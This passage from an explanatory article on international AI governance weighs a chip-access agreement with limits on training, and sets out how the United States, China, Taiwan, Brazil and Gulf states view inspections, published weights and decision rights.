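The bargain is weaker for China, which makes some of its own AI chips. Belfield thought an agency made up of American allies was more likely than one that included China. An agreement without China would leave out the country with the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power.

A state could also join, import chips and then leave. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement to limit AI, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three. A departing state would keep the chips it had bought and the knowledge its engineers had gained.

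Despite these weaknesses, chip access combined with a limit on training would cover more of what matters than either of the other designs. It would apply to chips, the scarcest asset, and to training, which uses them to produce new models. It would not control published weights, and it would affect knowledge only by limiting the machines people could use to apply it.

### States with the assets and states without them

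The United States has the most to lose from a broad agreement, since it leads in chip design and computing power. In September 2025 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The US government prefers export controls that it can change on its own, as it has done several times with those on Nvidia's chips.

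China supports a larger role for the UN and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. It also complains at the General Assembly about restrictions on peaceful technology while drafting export controls on its own AI. A universal agreement that protected access to chips would suit China well, at least until China could make enough of its own, but it would have less reason to welcome foreign inspectors.

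Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not a UN member and could not simply join a treaty open to UN members. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan accepts them under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Most governments have little of this hardware. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. China and the United States had 49 cloud regions with such processors, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes defends published weights as a way for countries with little hardware to run their own AI, and also proposes an international body similar to the nuclear agency, with safeguards built into the chips.

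That is one adviser's view, not Brazil's official position, but it resembles Brazil's 2011 request for a right to acquire technology. Belfield expects similar resentment from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips and could lose access under the agreement. These states might accept inspections in return for a dependable supply. They would find it harder to accept a rule against publishing weights, because they would lose free access to them.

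They would also want a share in decisions. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a scientific panel loses authority if it lacks either political legitimacy or scientific credibility. An inspection agency would face at least as much suspicion, because it could enter buildings. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could amend the whole agreement by themselves, while the other parties could only make recommendations. A small country would have less say over the agreement than it now has over the Arms Trade Treaty's list of weapons.
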